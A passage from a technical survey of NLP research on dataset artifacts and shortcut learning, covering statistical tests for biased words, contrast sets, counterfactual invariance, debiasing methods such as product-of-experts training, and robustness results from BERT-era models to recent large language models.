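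Their reason is that the rest of a text can always change what a word contributes. "Amazing" can follow "not", or the writer can mean it sarcastically, and a competent reader takes this into account. Let xᵢ = 1 mean that word i occurs in a text, and let y be the label. A competency problem is a task in which, for every word i and every label y,

p(y | xᵢ = 1) = 1 / (number of labels).

Under the assumption made by Gardner and colleagues, half of the texts containing "amazing" would be positive in a task with two labels, though combinations of words could still determine the label completely. This assumption describes an ideal test of understanding rather than a typical collection of reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that somebody building a practical sentiment classifier should use the correlation between "amazing" and positive labels.

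### How writers' habits bias a dataset

To model the effect of habits, Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who draws texts from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever a text contains word i and has the negative label, the writer rejects it with probability rᵢ and draws again. Suppose the writer considers 100 texts with "amazing", 50 of each label, and rejects 80 percent of the negative ones. That leaves 50 positive texts and 10 negative ones, so 83 percent are positive. In general, the positive share is

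1 / (2 − rᵢ),

which rises from one half when there is no bias to 1 when the writer rejects every negative case. Real writers don't work this way, but the model gives the same result as many of their habits.

Collecting more text from the same writers leaves the share at 83 percent. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they all read the same instructions, as SNLI's writers did.

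### A test for each word

Even in an unbiased dataset, chance will make some words lean toward one label. To tell chance from bias, Gardner and colleagues compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. In SNLI p₀ is 1/3. If a word has one label half the time and occurs 40 times, z is 0.167 / 0.075, or about 2.2. If it occurs 400 times, z is about 7.1.

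With 28,000 words to test, a z of 2.2 will often arise by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide a significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. A word that appears with one label half the time must then occur about 200 times to count as an artifact, or about 7,700 times if it appears with that label 36 percent of the time.

Larger datasets show more artifacts because z grows with the square root of the number of examples. Ten times as much data from the same writers multiplies the z of every biased word by about 3.2, so weaker biases cross the threshold. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer artifacts in a sample of about a quarter of SNLI than in the whole dataset. But the words don't predict the label any better in the larger dataset. A high z means that a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but for a very common word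 the correlation may still be weak.

Gururangan and colleagues computed pointwise mutual information between words and labels. This measure depends mainly on the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, so it misses common words that appear only slightly more often with one label than with the others.

### What the test finds

Very many words in SNLI cross the threshold, including "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) give values for some of the most biased words in the hypotheses: 102 for "outside" (entailment), 93 for "sleeping" and 68 for "nobody" (both contradiction).

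Gardner and colleagues also tested verb-preposition pairs in a collection of parsed English sentences. Many of the pairs in the contrast set for prepositional attachment were near or above the threshold. A parser that had learned the usual attachment for each pair would often fail when an editor switched it, which may explain the low consistency on that set. But Gardner and colleagues say that some strongly correlated pairs are not artifacts, because grammar almost determines the answer. For example, "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or unusual phrases. This exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that all simple correlations are spurious.

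To test whether models pick up these correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models single words as inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. The researchers note that single words are very unnatural inputs. The high-z groups probably also mix strong clues such as "nobody" with weak ones such as "to", so the averages don't show that the weak ones matter.

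*CKBP v2* (2023) later applied the test to a new commonsense dataset, where 83 of 3,852 words counted as artifacts. That share is low, but the test detects less in a small dataset, so the result doesn't prove that the data is less biased than SNLI. For benchmarks used with large language models, *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) takes a more direct approach and trains simple classifiers to predict the answers from single words and word pairs.

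### When small edits remove the bias

Suppose 300 reviews contain "amazing", 200 of them positive and 100 negative. An editor changes each review but keeps that word. If every edit reverses the sentiment, 100 of the edited reviews are positive and 200 are negative, so "amazing" is as strong a clue as before but for the opposite label. If the editor reverses the sentiment of only half the reviews in each group, 150 of the edited reviews are positive and 150 are negative.

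Gardner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let sᵢ be the probability that an edit changed the label of a text that now contains word i. If edits to different words are independent, the edited data is unbiased for word i only if at least one of three conditions holds: the original data was unbiased for that word, sᵢ is one half, or the edit always changed whether the word was present. Changing every word in every edit is impractical, so they advise editors to change the label about half the time.

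The published contrast sets fit this result. In BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the median sᵢ was 0.43, and almost no words in the edited questions crossed the threshold. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit reversed the sentiment, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals.

The advice applies to edited data used on its own. Kaushik and colleagues trained on originals and edits together, and in that case reversing every label balances each word. Reversing only half would leave 350 positive and 250 negative reviews with "amazing". The independence assumption is also unrealistic for human editors, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. An editor who keeps adding "not" to reverse a review creates a new artifact.

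### Correlated words that do and don't matter

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects to treating all correlations alike. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new text than one that relies on "amazing".

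Gardner and colleagues require each word to be uninformative, meaning that it doesn't predict the label by itself. The label is invariant to a word if replacing the word never changes the correct label. "Pizza" shows that a word can be informative even though the label is invariant to it. A word can also be uninformative even though the label isn't invariant to it. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of reviews saying "was amazing", "wasn't amazing", "was awful" and "wasn't awful". Half the reviews containing "amazing" are then positive, so the word doesn't predict the label, but replacing it with "awful" always changes the label.

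Such a perfect balance is very unlikely in real text. Most people who call something amazing mean it, so the word will predict positive sentiment even if nobody's habits have distorted the data. Eisenstein recommends focusing on words like "pizza", which predict the label but shouldn't affect it. Statistics on the dataset can't identify these words, so someone who knows the task has to. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a review of 287 papers, found that very few used a formal causal definition of "spurious". More often, the criterion was whether the correlation was relevant to the task, held on new data, resembled human reasoning or caused harm.

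Negation is a harder case. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out that "not" is often necessary for the right label but not sufficient. Removing "not" from "the differential will not grow" can turn a contradiction into something else, so a model should respond to the word, but it should not answer "contradiction" whenever it occurs. They make the same point about word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

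This makes challenge sets harder to interpret, because a test that keeps such a feature fixed has to change something else to get a different label. On pairs with high overlap and no entailment, RoBERTa scored 56.2 percent in HANS but 93.6 percent in MultiNLI. Joshi and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar constructions account for part of the failure on HANS. That is plausible, although the MultiNLI pairs may contain other clues, such as a negation in only one sentence.

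### What full balancing would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough, because combinations of words can still have spurious correlations with labels. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, every word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorize the four word pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

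Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but the same problem arises with longer phrases. If every combination up to the length of the longest text is equally common with each label, the texts contain no information about the labels, so a model can't learn to predict them. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

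Wu and colleagues' attempt to balance SNLI illustrates the difficulty. Their program repeatedly found the features most correlated with each label and rejected new examples that contained them. It kept only 127,000 of 549,000 examples. They then added filtered examples written by a language model, which brought the total to 928,000. The highest z fell from 436 (for the prediction of a hypothesis-only model) to about 17, still well above 5. Words such as "championship" and "politician" were now among the most biased.

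Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balancing is desirable. When a text leaves something out, people rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model should likewise treat "amazing" as praise unless the context suggests otherwise. They would keep that association and add more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that a model learns to interpret "not amazing" even if "amazing" appeared only as praise in its training data. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default can do harm.

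They also propose letting models decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The classifier labeled it "positive" with 99.99 percent confidence, apparently because of the words "great" and "surprise".

This is a strong argument against fully balancing training data, but a weaker one against testing on balanced data. A test set in which half the examples containing "amazing" are positive can show whether a model relies on the word's default positive meaning even when the context overrides it.

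### Invariance and the causes of the data

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the invariance tests used in behavioral testing. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

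What belongs in Z depends on the task. Changing "amazing" to "awful" in a review should change the star rating a model predicts, but arguably not its prediction of how many readers will find the review helpful. Veitch and colleagues use sentiment as Z in the helpfulness task.

Nobody can observe how each review would have read with a different genre, but it is possible to derive conditions that ordinary data can check. The right condition depends on what caused the data. A film's rating reflects an opinion that the reviewer had before writing, so the label is a cause of the text. In this case, predictions should not depend on genre among reviews with the same rating. Overall rates can still differ. If 80 percent of romance reviews but only 40 percent of horror reviews are positive, even a perfect model will predict "positive" more often for romance, and forcing the two rates to be equal would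 create errors. Helpfulness votes, by contrast, come after the text. If sentiment and votes are linked only because some outside factor affects both (book reviews, for example, may be more cheerful and also attract more votes), predictions of the votes should not depend on sentiment at all.

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews so that they carried irrelevant information correlated with the rating. Reversing the alteration changed 1.4 percent of predictions with the appropriate penalty and, at best, 2.8 percent with the other. In a test with real reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to changes that should not have mattered.

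They also applied the appropriate penalty to negation in MultiNLI, which greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, with little loss overall. The condition they enforced is reasonable, because a perfect model would give the same predictions for contradictions with and without a negation. Strict invariance to negation would be wrong, since "not" often changes the correct label.

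Meeting such a condition does not guarantee invariance, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that it does not guarantee even a minimum degree of invariance. Suppose a model calls a review of a man's film positive if the review has an even number of words, and a review of a woman's film positive if the number is odd. If even and odd lengths are equally common in each group, the model calls half of each group positive, as it would if it ignored gender and used only length. But changing "his film" to "her film" reverses every prediction. Statistics on unedited text can therefore reveal some failures of invariance but can't rule them out, so a tester still has to edit the text and compare the predictions.

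### Why a model uses the correlation

The sampling model explains how a correlation gets into the data, but not why a trained model would rely on it when the rest of the text determines the label. Gardner and colleagues suggest one reason, based on a task's sensitivity at a given input, which is the number of single changes that would alter the correct answer. A random sample rarely contains two texts that differ in one word, so a model that responds to few such changes can fit the sample even if the task is highly sensitive. Edited examples help because they show which small changes alter the answer.

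Later theory supports this for transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and current language models. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers an explanation of their preference for functions with low sensitivity, and *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves this preference for networks with random starting weights. For long enough inputs, these networks always have some input for which no single change alters the output, an extreme form of overstability. The theory also predicts that transformers can hardly learn to report the first symbol of a sequence, but in experiments they learn to do so at practical lengths.

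Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that the training method is another reason for shortcut learning. They made 1,000 artificial examples, each with one number that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90 percent of the time but was ten times larger, and 298 random numbers. A linear model trained on these examples got all of them right. On new data in which the shortcut matched only 10 percent of the time, it scored below 40 percent, although using only the reliable number would have given it a perfect score.

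Standard training favors small weights, and the shortcut's values were so large that a small weight on it was enough to classify most examples. The model fitted the exceptions by memorizing their random numbers, which did not help on new data. Puli and colleagues prove that in this setting, a linear model that classifies every training example by the same margin must use only the reliable number. Changing the training objective can therefore remove a shortcut without changing the data.

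## Training experiments on whether shortcuts can be removed

Puli and colleagues removed a shortcut from a small linear model by changing how they trained it. Other researchers have tried this with language models. They change one thing about the training, keep the test fixed and see whether the score changes. The test is usually HANS, where a model that always follows the overlap shortcut scores 50 percent overall.

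### The same training 100 times

Scores also move by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run used the same pretrained weights and the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small output layer differed. Accuracy in percent:

| Test examples | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
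|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, overlap shortcut wrong | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HANS, subsequence shortcut wrong | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent shortcut wrong | 3 | 13 | 24 |

On MultiNLI, pairs of runs gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average, so the ordinary test hardly distinguishes them. But on subject-object swaps, one run got every example wrong and another got two thirds right.

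Scores on the overlap examples have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. Suppose a researcher trains one ordinary BERT and one with a modification that has no effect. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × 12 ≈ 17 points. With five runs of each, the difference between the average scores still has a standard deviation of 12 × √(2/5) ≈ 7.6 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. A single run is therefore weak evidence about which model or training method handles these examples better. It can still support some conclusions. For example, all 100 runs failed on passives, so bad luck does not explain that failure.

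D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found similar variation in medical imaging and other fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They describe training as "underspecified" whenever it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that many solutions fit MultiNLI about equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a training run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same 100 models that supports this. In that work, the models that did well on the overlap examples and those that failed lie in separate "basins", regions of low error in the space of possible weights.

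### Learning from rare counterexamples

Better pretraining raises HANS scores. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested five runs of each model. A network with BERT's design but no pretraining averaged 49.9 percent on HANS, pretrained BERT 62.5 percent, and the larger version of RoBERTa 77.1 percent.

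Perhaps pretraining teaches a model enough grammar to resist the shortcut without further help. Tu and colleagues thought it more likely that pretrained models learn more from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. They counted 727 such pairs in MultiNLI, about 0.2 percent of the total. (The makers of HANS counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.)

To test this, Tu and colleagues deleted non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with the highest-overlap pairs. After they deleted 6.4 percent of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50 percent on HANS, no better than networks without pretraining. Deleting the same number of random examples did not have this effect. Since 6.4 percent is about 25,000 pairs, examples with high but incomplete overlap probably help on HANS too. The deletions also make the shortcut more reliable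 on the remaining data, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

The models learned these rare examples late. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI leveled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers often stop training when the held-out score stops improving, which would be too early here.

Some counterexamples are also harder to learn from than others. Tu and colleagues used a second challenge set, PAWS, which has pairs of questions with the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" After training on ordinary Quora question pairs, BERT scored 36.1 percent on PAWS, while the network without pretraining scored 40.6 percent. PAWS sentences are about twice as long as those in HANS and have more complex grammar. When trained directly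 on about 12,000 challenge examples, the models quickly reached 100 percent on HANS but only about 90 percent on PAWS.

Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT's PAWS score to 45.9 percent. Tu and colleagues then deleted 228 counterexamples from the 364,000 Quora pairs, and the score fell to 38.2 percent. Deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3 percent. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because deleting so few pairs changes little else about the data. The extra datasets seem to have helped mainly by making the counterexamples easier to learn from.

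### Training next to a model of the shortcut

If counterexamples are rare, training can give them more influence. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, independently proposed a way to do this, known as a product of experts. They first train a simple model that knows only the shortcut, such as a classifier that receives measures of word overlap, and freeze it. They then train the main model together with the frozen one. If b(k) is the shortcut model's probability for label k and p(k) is the main model's, the combined prediction is

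p̂(k) = p(k) · b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) · b(j).

Training adjusts only the main model, so as to make p̂ correct. At test time the main model answers alone.

Suppose all the words of a hypothesis occur in its premise, and the shortcut model gives "entailment" 90 percent and the other two labels 5 percent each. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label a third. The combined prediction is then the same as the shortcut model's. In ordinary training, an example pushes up the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p(correct). In product training, the push is 1 − p̂(correct):

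| Example | b(correct) | Push in ordinary training | Push in product training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap, "entailment" correct | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| High overlap, "neutral" correct | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Shortcut model undecided | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first example teaches the main model little because the combined prediction is already nearly right. The counterexample in the second row provides a training signal more than nine times as strong. If 90 percent of high-overlap pairs are entailments, the main model gains nothing by relearning this.

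#### Gains and costs

In Clark and colleagues' experiment, product training raised BERT's HANS score from 62.4 to 67.9 percent and lowered its MultiNLI score from 84.2 to 83.0 percent. A simpler method did slightly better, scoring 69.2 and 83.5 percent. It trains the main model alone but weights each example by 1 − b(correct), so examples the shortcut model gets right count for less. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

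He and colleagues report much larger gains. They scored BERT by its F1 for the label "non-entailment", calculated over examples rather than words. On HANS's overlap examples, F1 rose from 7.8 to 70.9 when the shortcut model used handmade overlap features, and MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5 to 81.7 percent. But F1 rose further, to 79.8, when the shortcut model was given only the hypothesis and so could not use overlap. Removing the overlap shortcut therefore can't explain all of the gains. Chance may have contributed, and so may training time, since He and colleagues gave BERT eight passes through the data with their method and four without it.

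Weaker models lost more accuracy when trained to avoid the shortcut. The Decomposable Attention model, which ignores word order, fell from 72.2 to 58.8 percent on MultiNLI with the same handmade features, presumably because it had little else to learn from. Deleting every example that the shortcut model got right did even more harm, cutting BERT's MultiNLI accuracy to 51.7 percent and its F1 for entailed overlap examples in HANS from 67.2 to 10.0. BERT had apparently learned the reverse shortcut, that high overlap means "not entailed".

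Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, countered clues in the hypothesis by weighting each example by roughly one divided by the probability of its label given the hypothesis alone. They trained the neural network DIIN on MultiNLI and tested it on two datasets whose hypotheses were not written to fit a label. Accuracy rose from 41.2 to 48.6 percent on one and from 56.7 to 57.2 percent on the other, but fell from 76.2 to 66.7 percent on matched MultiNLI. Some of that loss is harmless, because the model can no longer benefit from the clues. But accuracy also fell by four points on the "hard" MultiNLI examples, where the clues don't work, so the weighting seems to have also reduced the model's real skill.

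#### Knowing the shortcut in advance

All these methods need someone to describe the shortcut first, and they work better when the description fits the test. Clark and colleagues also tried the method on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, with a shortcut model that chose the sentence most similar to the question. Product training raised F1 on AddSent from 42.5 to 44.4, and to 47.2 when the shortcut model ignored pronouns and numbers. They made this change because the distractors never repeat a pronoun or number from the question, which a developer facing an unknown weakness would not know.

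In a more flexible version, the main model sets how much weight the shortcut model gets on each example. This version reached an F1 of 51.8 on AddSent, but F1 on ordinary questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9. Clark and colleagues tuned one of its settings on the test set because they had no other suitable data, so the AddSent score is probably too high.

Training can't remove a shortcut, even one that has been described perfectly, if the training data contains no counterexamples. He et al. added a word to each SNLI hypothesis as a clue to the label. When the clue was correct in 90 percent of training examples, ordinary training lost about 20 points on a test with random clues, while product training lost at most about five. If the clue is always correct, the shortcut model is always right, so the main model receives no gradient and learns nothing.

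### Searching for shortcuts automatically

*UNMASK* presents a method that searches for shortcuts automatically. GPT-4o reads batches of MultiNLI pairs without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a one-line program that returns true or false. One program checks whether the sentences share more than half their words. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data then identify the patterns that predict a label. From 625 proposals, the method selected ten, including negation in the hypothesis and several measures of overlap.

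The next step tests whether a model uses each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and the program measures how much the model's probability for the label associated with the pattern drops. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The tenth, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, predicts contradiction 83 percent of the time, but neither model showed a significant effect. That test had only 27 rewritten pairs, too few to rule out that the models use it.

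Product training with the confirmed patterns raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4 to 63.8 percent, while its MultiNLI score fell from 84.6 to 83.7. The HANS score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three runs. RoBERTa's HANS score rose from 74.5 to 78.0 percent. BERT's gain looks large partly because its starting score was low. Tu and colleagues got about 62 percent from BERT without any treatment, as did Clark and colleagues. The difference may come from training time. The five passes used here, in batches of 1,024 examples, make about 1,900 weight updates, whereas Tu and colleagues' 20 passes in batches of 32 make about 245,000. A short training run would leave many of the rare counterexamples unlearned.

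The best remedy also depended on the task. In toxic comment classification, *UNMASK* measured accuracy on the combination of label and demographic group where the model was least accurate. Product training raised this accuracy from 59.0 to 66.0 percent, while retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups of examples raised it to 71.8 percent. Retraining the last layer did not help on NLI.

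Automatic search weakens the objection that someone must know the shortcut beforehand, since it rediscovered the overlap and negation shortcuts without instructions to look for them. But GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of these well-known cases. The search also misses shortcuts that a one-line program can't express, such as reliance on topic or style.

### Training on text from a language model

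Some changes in training could strengthen a shortcut. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* examines the worry that a language model will exaggerate the patterns in its training data and pass them on. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B to classify MultiNLI pairs and another to write new ones. The second copy wrote 1.8 million pairs, and the researchers trained the classifier further on samples of 18,020 to 73,080 of them.

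The generated data favored the overlap shortcut somewhat more than the original data did. All the words of the hypothesis occurred in the premise in 1.5 percent of the generated pairs, compared with 0.6 percent of the original ones. Among pairs with this full overlap, 92 percent were labeled "entailment" in the generated data, compared with 90 percent in the original data.

The researchers expected scores to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS. They repeated the experiment with classifiers first trained on between zero and 391,722 original examples, and saw the expected pattern clearly only for the one that had started with 20,000. Adding original data usually raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than adding the same amount of generated data. If Llama varies between runs as much as BERT does, it would take many repetitions to tell how much of that difference is real.

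As a check, the researchers selected generated pairs so that every entailed hypothesis used only words from its premise and no other hypothesis did. Training on these pairs drove accuracy toward zero on the HANS examples where the overlap shortcut is wrong. The experiment could therefore detect a strongly biased dataset, and the unselected Llama text was much less harmful.

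## Old tests run on newer models

The models that failed HANS, AddSent and the first CheckList tests are now at least seven years old. In 2021 Bowman warned against citing such failures as limits of newer systems. Bowman called this habit "underclaiming", which means implying that the best current systems are much less capable than they are.

### Failures that outlive their models

Jia and Liang's distracting sentences are the main example. The systems they tested in 2017 learned reading comprehension from SQuAD alone, without BERT-style pretraining. Researchers kept citing the result without naming the systems, and Linzen used it in 2020 to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". By then, newer models had already done much better. F1 scores, with Jia and Liang's human scores for comparison:

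| | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (group of models) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| People | 2017 | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

The gap between model scores and a perfect score on AddSent halved in two years, from 61 points to 31. But XLNet still lost 12 points from SQuAD to AddOneSent, while people lost about three.

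In a second example, the Winograd test in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a 2020 model that researchers can use in nearly the same way, scored 96 percent. Yet researchers still usually studied BERT. In Bowman's random sample of ten papers that analyzed pretrained models at a 2021 conference, five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. Anyone reading that literature would compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, still looks for NLI shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa.

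Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should make clear what kind of model it was, whether it is significantly less capable than the current state of the art, and whether the test was deliberately set up to trick that model or one like it. The rule covers only failures because developers try to preserve a model's successes in the next model and fix its failures.

Underclaiming can do harm. A company that sees its system working well will stop listening to researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias.

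### Larger models, same tests

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) checked how much had changed since BERT. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, including RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5, and also ran some tests on prompted models such as Mistral 7B.

They first collected 101 pairings of a training set with a different test set from papers published between 2020 and 2022. In 14 of these, at least one model scored over 90 percent on the ordinary test and at most three points lower on the other. These pairings are no longer very informative. Two examples are training on MultiNLI and testing on SNLI, and training on MultiNLI and testing on its own mismatched genres.

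Many challenge sets were still hard. The table shows the best score on each by any model that had reached at least 85 on its ordinary test, so different rows can describe different models. The reading comprehension rows for SQuAD give F1, and the others give accuracy in percent:

| Test | Best score | Points below ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews edited by experts (contrast set) | 95.7 | 0.3 |
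| Glockner and colleagues' word replacements | 97.9 | −6.7 |
| HANS, overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| SNLI pairs edited by crowd workers | 82.9 | 9.2 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| PAWS (reordered questions) | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| AddSent | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| AddOneSent | 85.0 | 8.8 |
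| BoolQ contrast set | 79.3 | 9.9 |

Sentiment classifiers had largely stopped failing. On HANS, the best model had overcome the overlap shortcut but no model had fully overcome the other two. (Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9 percent for HANS as a whole, which can't be right. Its three parts are equally large, and the best scores on them average only 80 percent.)

The training data seems to matter as well as the model. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on WANLI, a newer NLI dataset, did about as well on every part of HANS as on its ordinary test. But it scored only 78.3 percent on the ordinary test, which makes a large drop less likely.

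The CheckList results were worse. All the models were at least 89 percent accurate on the Quora duplicate-question benchmark, but none scored above 95 percent on even half of the 53 CheckList tests for that task. Larger models usually did better, but the gains leveled off, and scores on some tests fell as models grew. On seven tests, no model exceeded 60 percent. Some of those failures may come from flaws in the tests, since a few of the original CheckList expectations for this task were doubtful.

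Gupta and colleagues prompted Flan-T5-11B with contrast sets, though the model had already been trained on nearly all the datasets involved. It did better than the 2020 models on the ordinary versions of almost all the tasks. Its consistency was also well above the 2020 figures on film reviews and three other datasets, but not on BoolQ or DROP. Asking it to write out its reasoning did not help. Llama 2, a newer model, was less consistent on average.

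These results suggest that size alone did not make models robust, at least up to 13 billion parameters. They provide little evidence about the much larger models that companies were already selling.

### Recounting successful attacks

Gupta and colleagues also reexamined five attacks that alter words or characters, including TextFooler. The usual success rate counts every altered text that changes a correct prediction. They counted only those that also kept their true label and were missed by a detector placed in front of the model. They used GPT-4 to judge the labels, with an estimated error rate of 10 to 20 percent. The detector was a BERT model trained to recognize TextFooler's output.

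Under the new definition, TextFooler's success rate against one GPT-2 model on MultiNLI fell from 94.9 to 6 percent. Part of the fall is because TextFooler's edits changed the true label in about 40 percent of MultiNLI cases on average. This is consistent with earlier doubts about whether its substitutions preserve meaning.

That would still leave a success rate of about 55 percent, so the detector must account for most of the remaining drop. It wrongly flagged only 6.6 percent of unaltered MultiNLI pairs, so it was usable. But as in Hauser and colleagues' tests, the attacks did not account for the defense, so an attacker who knew about the detector might succeed more often. Without the detector, the model is also considerably more fragile than the 6 percent success rate suggests.

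### Small edits to six tasks

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of testing to large language models. GPT-4o made 17 kinds of small edit to existing test items, including misspellings, negation, casual style and Singlish (Singaporean creole English). People then checked whether each edited item was still solvable and whether its answer had changed. Each combination of edit type and task had about 100 items.

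The measure compares each item with its edited version. Let oᵢ be 1 if the model gets the original item i right and 0 if not, and let mᵢ be the same for the edited version. The "unrobustness" score is

U = (100 / N) · Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|.

If a model goes from right to wrong on six items out of 100 and from wrong to right on four, U is 10, although its accuracy has fallen by only two points. Average scores on four of the tasks, where lower is better:

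| Model | Finding names | Resolving pronouns | School arithmetic | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 7.4 | 12.7 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 12.7 | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.4 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 12.3 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the two reasoning models, were the most robust on arithmetic but the least robust at finding names. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit to expect did not consistently help.

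As in metamorphic tests, some of this instability may be chance, because U includes changes that would occur between runs anyway. If a model had an independent 95 percent chance of success on each attempt, its U would be 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent without any edit. Real models' results vary less between runs than this, but U scores of 8 or 9 for following instructions are hard to interpret without comparing two runs on unedited items.

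Negation stands out more clearly, with an average U across the models of 12.8 on arithmetic, compared with 2.9 for all edits, and 23.2 on following instructions, compared with 10.5. In arithmetic problems the models often ignored the changed premise, which Otmakhova and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had memorized the problems. GPT-5 had the lowest score of the five models, 7.0.

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust only to superficial edits, but their figures suggest that the improvement extends to some less superficial edits. Between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, U on arithmetic fell from 12 to 5 for changes such as synonyms and from 16 to 6 for casual style, neither of which is superficial in the way a typo is. For negation, it fell only from 22 to 18.

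#### What goes wrong with "not"

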